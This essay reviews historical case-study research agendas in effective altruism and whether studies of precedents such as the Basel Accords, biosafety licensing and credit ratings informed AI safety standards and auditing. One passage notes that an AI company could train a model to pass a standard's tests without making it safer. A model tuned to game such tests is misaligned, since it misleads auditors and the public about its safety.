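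Karnofsky already had a plan that the studies would help to improve. Somebody would publish a standard for AI companies. Under it, they might, for example, test whether a model could do a certain dangerous thing and, if it could, hold the model back until they had safeguards. Some companies would promise to follow the standard because they agreed with it, wanted good publicity, or expected regulation and hoped to influence the rules. Breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Over time the standard could become stricter and better enforced, and governments could eventually write the tested version into law.

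His questions covered each stage of this plan. He wanted to know who writes and revises a standard, how it started, and whether it came before or after the accidents it was supposed to prevent. On auditing, he asked who does it, how much access the auditors get, how anyone knows whether they are good, and what stops companies from gaming the audits. He also asked what compliance costs, what happens to a company that stops complying, and whether early voluntary standards influenced later regulation.

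Karnofsky preferred high-stakes standards that companies adopt for the public's benefit, because customers already reward companies for reliable or compatible products. He was especially interested in risks that are hard to assess, so he thought financial regulation was promising. An auditor can count the hens in a barn, but finding out what an AI model is capable of can take a lot of knowledge and creativity. He also wanted standards more complex than checklists, with precautions that depend on how strongly a system shows a dangerous property.

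He also asked for examples of failures and suggested bond credit ratings. Investors and regulators had come to depend on private agencies to judge how safe bonds were, and the agencies' mistakes led some supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk.

Karnofsky offered Open Philanthropy funding for up to 50 hours of work per study by default, at $75 an hour or more. Applicants did not need to be experts in the subject. He expected most good studies to be 10 to 50 pages long, with clear citations and main points that a reader could pick up in one to three pages.

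### The forty studies

In June 2024 Karnofsky published a list of the forty studies whose authors had agreed to share them. Eight cover medicine, biology and chemicals; six cover nuclear technology, five finance and four aviation. Cybersecurity and the environment have two each, and the remaining thirteen include advertising rules, drug testing in boxing and NASA's precautions against hypothetical life on the Moon. The list contains somewhat fewer than forty separate precedents, because the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Basel banking rules each appear twice and one entry is about withdrawing AI models after release. Harris wrote the study of the fair trade movement.

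One of the more encouraging cases is Canada's biosafety rules, which Rose Hadshar presented as a possible example of regulation done well. Since 2015, people in Canada who work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group have generally needed a federal licence, whether they are at a university or a private company, and licence holders must report laboratory infections. The licence requirement applies regardless of who pays for the research, unlike the American guidelines that followed Asilomar, so a similar law would suit AI companies better than funding conditions would. But, as with Asilomar, no one can say whether the rules have prevented a catastrophe.

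The Basel Accords, which Conrad Kunadu studied, have a more mixed record. In 1988 banking supervisors from a small group of rich countries agreed that large international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. The agreement had no legal force, but more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, so a voluntary standard can become law almost everywhere. Banks could also game it easily, because a loan to a shaky company carried the same weight as a loan to a sound one. A bank could therefore take more risk for a higher return without holding more capital. An AI company could similarly train a model to do well on the tests in a standard without making it much safer.

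Karnofsky had also done a short study of farm animal welfare standards himself, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who works in that field. Nearly every producer follows the standards that codify what most farms already do, but fewer take part in the stricter ones. Revisions tend to keep participation at roughly the same level, so the people who write the first draft may determine how demanding a standard will ever be. Bollard thought protests by activists who had no part in writing the standards had helped persuade many companies to adopt stricter ones.

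Karnofsky said he found the studies informative and had hoped to write up his reflections after reading them all. He published only the list at the time, and he does not seem to have published the reflections since.

### What the narrower agendas gain and lose

| Agenda | Breadth | Decision it serves | Method | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2020 | Ten areas of history | Mostly which long-term risks to work on; none given for technology or weapons | Left open | None offered |
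| Harris, 2020 | Nine topics | Strategy for animal advocates and for people trying to prevent extreme suffering | Mostly case studies, perhaps with a time limit | The Sentience Institute did some of the work itself |
| 80,000 Hours | Questions in 19 disciplines | What a researcher should work on | Case studies for technology governance | None offered |
| Dafoe, 2018 | AI governance as a whole | How to govern AI | Varies by question | An Oxford research centre |
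| Karnofsky, 2022 | Eleven questions about AI | Where funders, companies and governments should put money and effort | Mainly scenarios, argument and modelling | Possible later support |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | One kind of precedent | How to design AI safety standards | Case studies with set questions | $75 an hour or more |

Of the six agendas, only the 2023 call specified what to study, which questions to answer, how long to spend and the pay. Its disadvantage is that Karnofsky had chosen the plan before anyone did the research. Forty studies of standards can show how to write better standards, but they are unlikely to show that AI companies need something different, such as a treaty or a ban. Aird's list leaves room for that kind of answer. The time limit also favours industries with good published records, because 50 hours is enough to read the main documents and interview a few people, but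 too short for extended archival research.

A more serious difficulty, raised by a commenter on the call, is that people in many industries broadly agree on how to check that a product is safe, but nobody knows how to check this for a sufficiently powerful AI system. The most useful cases would therefore be standards written while experts were still confused about what safety required.

In reply to the call, a member of the European committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act said that disagreement among experts is less of a problem than it looks. If the experts cannot agree on any way to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard contains no route to approval, and the company cannot use it to sell the system in Europe. The act offers some other routes, but the committee member did not think companies could use them to escape expert scrutiny. This answer works only where the standard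 is backed by law, because a company can decline to adopt a voluntary standard that it finds impossible to meet.

AI companies are also at a much earlier stage than airlines or banks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described their "if-then" commitments, promises to take certain precautions if a model shows certain abilities, as early attempts that the companies can test and improve. These commitments are often vague and given little justification, which tends not to be true of risk management in mature industries. So the most relevant part of a case study is probably the industry's first few years, when its rules were also rough. Karnofsky asked for the history of each standard as well as its present form.

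### The auditing question in December 2026

Karnofsky's questions about auditors have become urgent. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord containing voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

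Credit ratings are the most worrying precedent. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to keep them happy. AI companies are going to hire their own auditors too. Whether auditing fails in the same way will depend on the questions Karnofsky asked, especially how much the auditors get to see and whether anyone checks their work.

Experience with farm animal welfare gives some reason to think that even weak audits can help. Karnofsky learned that companies feel pressure to keep to a standard they have publicly accepted even when nobody audits them, because a whistleblower or undercover investigator might expose a false claim, which could lead to accusations of fraud. An AI company that falsely announced it had met its new safety standards would be taking a similar risk.

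## Was the research done, and did it change any decisions?

Unlike Karnofsky, Aird had no money to pay people to study the questions he cared about, and he thought volunteers had not got very far. He wrote that effective altruists without a background in history had made fairly brief analyses of many of his topics, and that other people had found these very interesting and had "possibly made big decisions based on them". But nobody had followed up with anything deeper. Aird didn't name any of the decisions, so his claim about them was a guess.

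### The two exceptions

Aird allowed one exception straight away and added a second when Harris pointed it out. The first was AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in technological progress. The researchers were not historians, but Aird thought they had been thorough. He also thought, very tentatively, that their study might be more useful for decisions than what most academic historians would have produced on the subject.

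AI Impacts wanted to know how likely AI is to improve in one sudden leap, which would leave people little time to prepare. Its researchers collected data on how technologies had improved in the past, such as the length of bridges, the power of explosives and the time needed to get a message across the Atlantic. For each new record, they worked out how far it exceeded what the earlier trend predicted, then divided the excess by the earlier rate of progress. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention put it 300 units above the trend, the jump equalled 150 years of progress at the earlier rate.

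The researchers found ten events that were clearly worth more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the 38 trends they studied contained at least one jump of that size. The share among all technologies is probably much lower, because they looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. Some jumps mattered little at the time. For example, the steamship Great Eastern was far bigger than any earlier ship, but it lost money as a passenger liner.

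Forecasters can use a figure like this as a starting point, and most historical research is less useful to them. But Aird's list played no part in this research. AI Impacts posted its summary of the results in April 2020, three months before the list, according to the EA Forum's *History* page.

The second exception was the Sentience Institute's research on social movements. Harris described it as a deeper follow-up to case studies by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors. Aird noted in his *Collection of EA-associated historical case study research* that Animal Charity Evaluators later called its studies "of variable quality" and stopped producing them.

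By mid-2021 the institute had finished five studies, covering British antislavery, fair trade, and American campaigns against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (2021), Harris compared them with several studies by other researchers and looked for findings that recurred across movements. He concluded that campaigners against animal farming should guard against small reforms backfiring, try a wider range of ways to change institutions, and spend less effort persuading individuals to change their diets.

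These are the kind of practical conclusions Aird had wanted, but Harris worried that the studies were so deep and rigorous that few people read them. The estimated reading time on the forum is more than two hours for the prisoners' rights study, compared with eleven minutes for his summary of the lessons.

### What followed

Few later studies plausibly resulted from the list. Most of the forum pages that link to it are other lists of ideas, newsletters and comments. The main exception is *What Helped the Voiceless?*, a long report by Mauricio Baker from October 2020. Baker did the research over a summer through a university programme, and he warned readers that he was not a professional historian.

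He wanted to know why societies had given legal protection or political representation to groups with little power to demand it. He concentrated on the abolition of slavery and the slave trade and on the extension of the vote to poorer people, and looked more briefly at other cases, including climate policy and the early governance of genetic engineering. He used these cases to build a model inspired by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of how countries become democratic. In the model, one group holds power and decides whether to include another, mostly by comparing what it would lose by including them with what it would lose by excluding them.

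Three factors in the model favour exclusion: profits from exploiting the group, other costs of including it (such as higher taxes), and hostile values, which often come from war. Four favour inclusion: the group's ability to resist, its usefulness as an ally, sympathetic values, and pressure from other societies.

In a shorter version of the report, Baker argues that the influence of the excluded and the self-interest of the powerful explain much more than sympathy does. Enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery there by revolt. Britain abolished its slave trade two or three years after that revolt drove out Napoleon's army, and passed emancipation one or two years after a huge rebellion in Jamaica. Rulers in central and eastern Europe ended serfdom because they thought it weakened their armies. New England, where slavery was less profitable, abolished it relatively early.

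Baker also attributes how much of this happened in the last few centuries to industrialisation, which brought people closer together and improved communication, so they could organise more easily. It also made elites easier to hurt, because rioters can do much more damage to a factory than to a landowner's fields.

If Baker is right, nobody should expect the moral circle to widen by itself to include animals and future generations, because they can't revolt and have nothing to offer as allies. He thinks sympathetic values often spread after a group gains power rather than before, though he calls this part of his theory speculative. He also infers that automating human labour on a massive scale would tend to erode democracy, because democracy has depended on ordinary people having real power.

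The case against relying on sympathy is persuasive, but the model is less well supported. Baker tested it on the same cases he had used to build it. He argues that it is too simple to have just been fitted to them, but with seven factors that nobody has measured, it could explain almost any outcome after the fact. Animal advocates would also learn more from movements led by sympathetic outsiders, which the campaigns for democracy mostly were not. When a commenter raised this point, Baker largely accepted it and replied that he was arguing against the simpler assumption that past progress will continue for groups with no voice.

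Researchers have since done a lot of work aimed at AI on the two topics Aird said least about, the regulation of technology and the spread of weapons. In 2022 Haydn Belfield used the stories of Szilárd and the nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg to warn that people can wrongly believe they are in an arms race. His essay has 494 points on the forum, compared with 91 for Aird's list. In 2025 Rose Hadshar examined Intelsat, the international organisation that ran a network of communications satellites, as a model for governing very advanced AI. The research organisation Forethought followed in February 2026 with a case study of the United Nations Charter.

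The other eight topics have received more uneven attention. The table gives one later work for each topic that has one. Of these works, only Baker's report is evidence that the list had any effect.

| Aird's topic | Later work |
|---|---|
| Growth and progress | Ben Garfinkel, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) |
| Collapse and recovery | Florian Jehn, *The people's history of collapse* (2025) |
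| Social and intellectual movements | JWS, *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* (2025) |
| Predictions | Karnofsky's review of three science fiction writers' forecasts (2022) |
| Moral circle expansion | Niki Dupuis, *Animal welfare in 1800* (2026) |
| Efforts to represent neglected populations | Baker (2020) |
| How long totalitarian regimes could have lasted | None found |
| Malevolent leaders | No study found, only a forum question from 2022, *Most harmful people in history?* |

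The three works from 2025 and 2026 take between 7 and 23 minutes to read, so Aird's complaint about brief analyses still partly applies. Academic historians have presumably also kept working on most of these subjects, but they rarely post their work on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Objections to the research

A friend told Aird that many of the topics looked like the history of whatever effective altruists were interested in, and that some had no clear path to any practical benefit. Aird thought this was basically fair. He agreed that working out those paths would be a sensible early step, but he would have been surprised if good research on any of the ten topics had turned out to be useless. He based this on his general argument for knowing a subject's history, which he admitted applies to far more than ten topics, so most of the friend's objection remains unanswered.

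In Harris's experience, a historical case study provides weak evidence on many strategic questions at once. It should shift a reader's views a little on each but will rarely settle any, so most of the benefit goes to people who read the study or at least a summary.

Aird wondered whether the researchers might be more useful than their reports, as resident experts whom others could consult before making a decision. Harris saw some value in this, but he didn't think he was much better placed than anyone else to say what the evidence meant for a particular choice. He could remember only two requests for that kind of advice.

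People can also choose cases to fit a conclusion they already hold. The political scientist Julia Morse discussed this in *Back to the future?*, a 2025 talk at Oxford on the promise and peril of historical analogies in AI governance. She observed that people who worry about an AI arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while people who worry about uncertainty want a scientific panel like the one on climate change. If people choose a precedent because it matches their worry, it adds little evidence that the worry was right. James Özden, who has researched how well protest works, made the complaint more bluntly in the title of a 2025 EA Forum post, *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*.

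A researcher can reduce this problem by fixing the rules for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out, but there may still be too few cases. Even if each of the seven factors in Baker's model could only be high or low, they could combine in 128 ways, and there haven't been enough abolitions of slavery to test them all. The abolitions also weren't independent of one another, since Britain pressed other countries to follow its example.

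Causes are hard to establish even within a single case. Commenting on Baker's report, Harris said he had several times seen many people claim that one event led to another, but then found that their sources relied on the order of events and an anecdote or two. Baker's dates for the slave revolts and the British laws leave the same doubt about whether the revolts led to the laws, because Britain also had a strong abolitionist movement.

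Some historical questions avoid these problems. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* grant report describes a project by Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, to collect data on close American referendums and estimate how long their effects last. A state where a measure wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.5 percent, so later differences in their laws are likely to be due to the vote. He went on to study more than 800 policies and found that winning a close vote made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later. That is good evidence that political victories can last, which matters to anyone trying to improve the long-term future. But there have been too few attempts to control dangerous new technologies, and too few close outcomes among them, to study them in the same way.

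### Did anyone act on it?

In a March 2022 forum post, *What pieces of historical research have been action-guiding*, Hadshar asked for historical work that had directly guided what people in effective altruism did, for example by changing how someone spent their time or by contributing to a grant. She also wanted to hear from people who had never come across a case.

Nobody named a decision that historical research had changed. One person suggested research on the collapse of civilisations but did not say what anyone had done because of it. Another listed several pieces of historical research and was glad they existed, but was not sure how much they had guided action. Oscar Buck wrote that he would be "kind of shocked" if historical research in the strict sense guided action directly. He thought historians were more useful for assembling evidence that people in other fields could use, such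 as reliable estimates of the Roman economy. Hadshar liked this account but remembered from her own studies that many historians do very narrow work on sources, and she thought some of that work had little value.

The thread has too few replies to show that historical research had no influence. But the people who replied were interested in the subject, so at least one of them might have been expected to know of a clear example.

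Tom Moynihan, an intellectual historian, gave a similar assessment of history as a career in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought historians could find valuable information, including facts that would completely change a person's priorities, and he praised a forum post of history topics that was probably Aird's. But historians don't know in advance what they are looking for or whether they will find anything useful. The career is also competitive, and he would not recommend it to someone who wants to be reliably useful. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that most research careers are like this, and that a few important discoveries make up for the many projects that achieve little. That is a good reason to fund many historians, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to become one.

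Lara Thurnherr, a recent graduate in history and philosophy, tried starting from other people's decisions instead. Early in 2023 she announced Rhyme in *Call for Cruxes by Rhyme, a Longtermist History Consultancy*. People working on AI governance would send her the questions their projects depended on, and she would look for relevant history. One imagined client wanted to know how much a governor's advisers had influenced past attempts to regulate technology in California, and another was trying to predict how Americans would react to the use of an AI weapon in combat. The service was free for a trial period of three to six months.

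By 6 April 2023 Thurnherr had received so many requests that she stopped accepting new ones. Harris could remember receiving two. Rhyme offered to answer questions that people already had, whereas Harris's readers had to work out for themselves how a study of prisoners' rights applied to them. There seems to be no public account of what Thurnherr delivered or whether her clients used it. Rhyme was also free, so many of the requests may have come from people who would not have paid for it, and their number is weak evidence of how much the answers were worth.

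RAND and the Long Run Institute came closer to policymakers in June 2024, when they held a one-day workshop in Washington. The twelve participants included two former members of Congress, business leaders and executive branch staff. They received two imagined accounts of 2045, in which AI had helped people flourish, and had to work out how society got there. They also received historical case studies on machines that replaced workers, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

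*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workshop's organisers thought the history had stretched participants' imaginations and kept the discussion realistic. But there was no comparison group without the case studies, and most participants already had some connection to the organisers. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops formally measure whether adding history helps.

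There seems to be no documented case in which historical research changed an AI law or an AI company's policy. Some influence may have gone unrecorded, because officials and executives seldom say which evidence persuaded them. Any such influence would most likely be on the safety commitments that AI companies have made since 2023, which resemble the plan Karnofsky described when he asked for case studies of standards. But he had that plan before anyone wrote the studies, so the resemblance alone isn't evidence that the studies had any effect.
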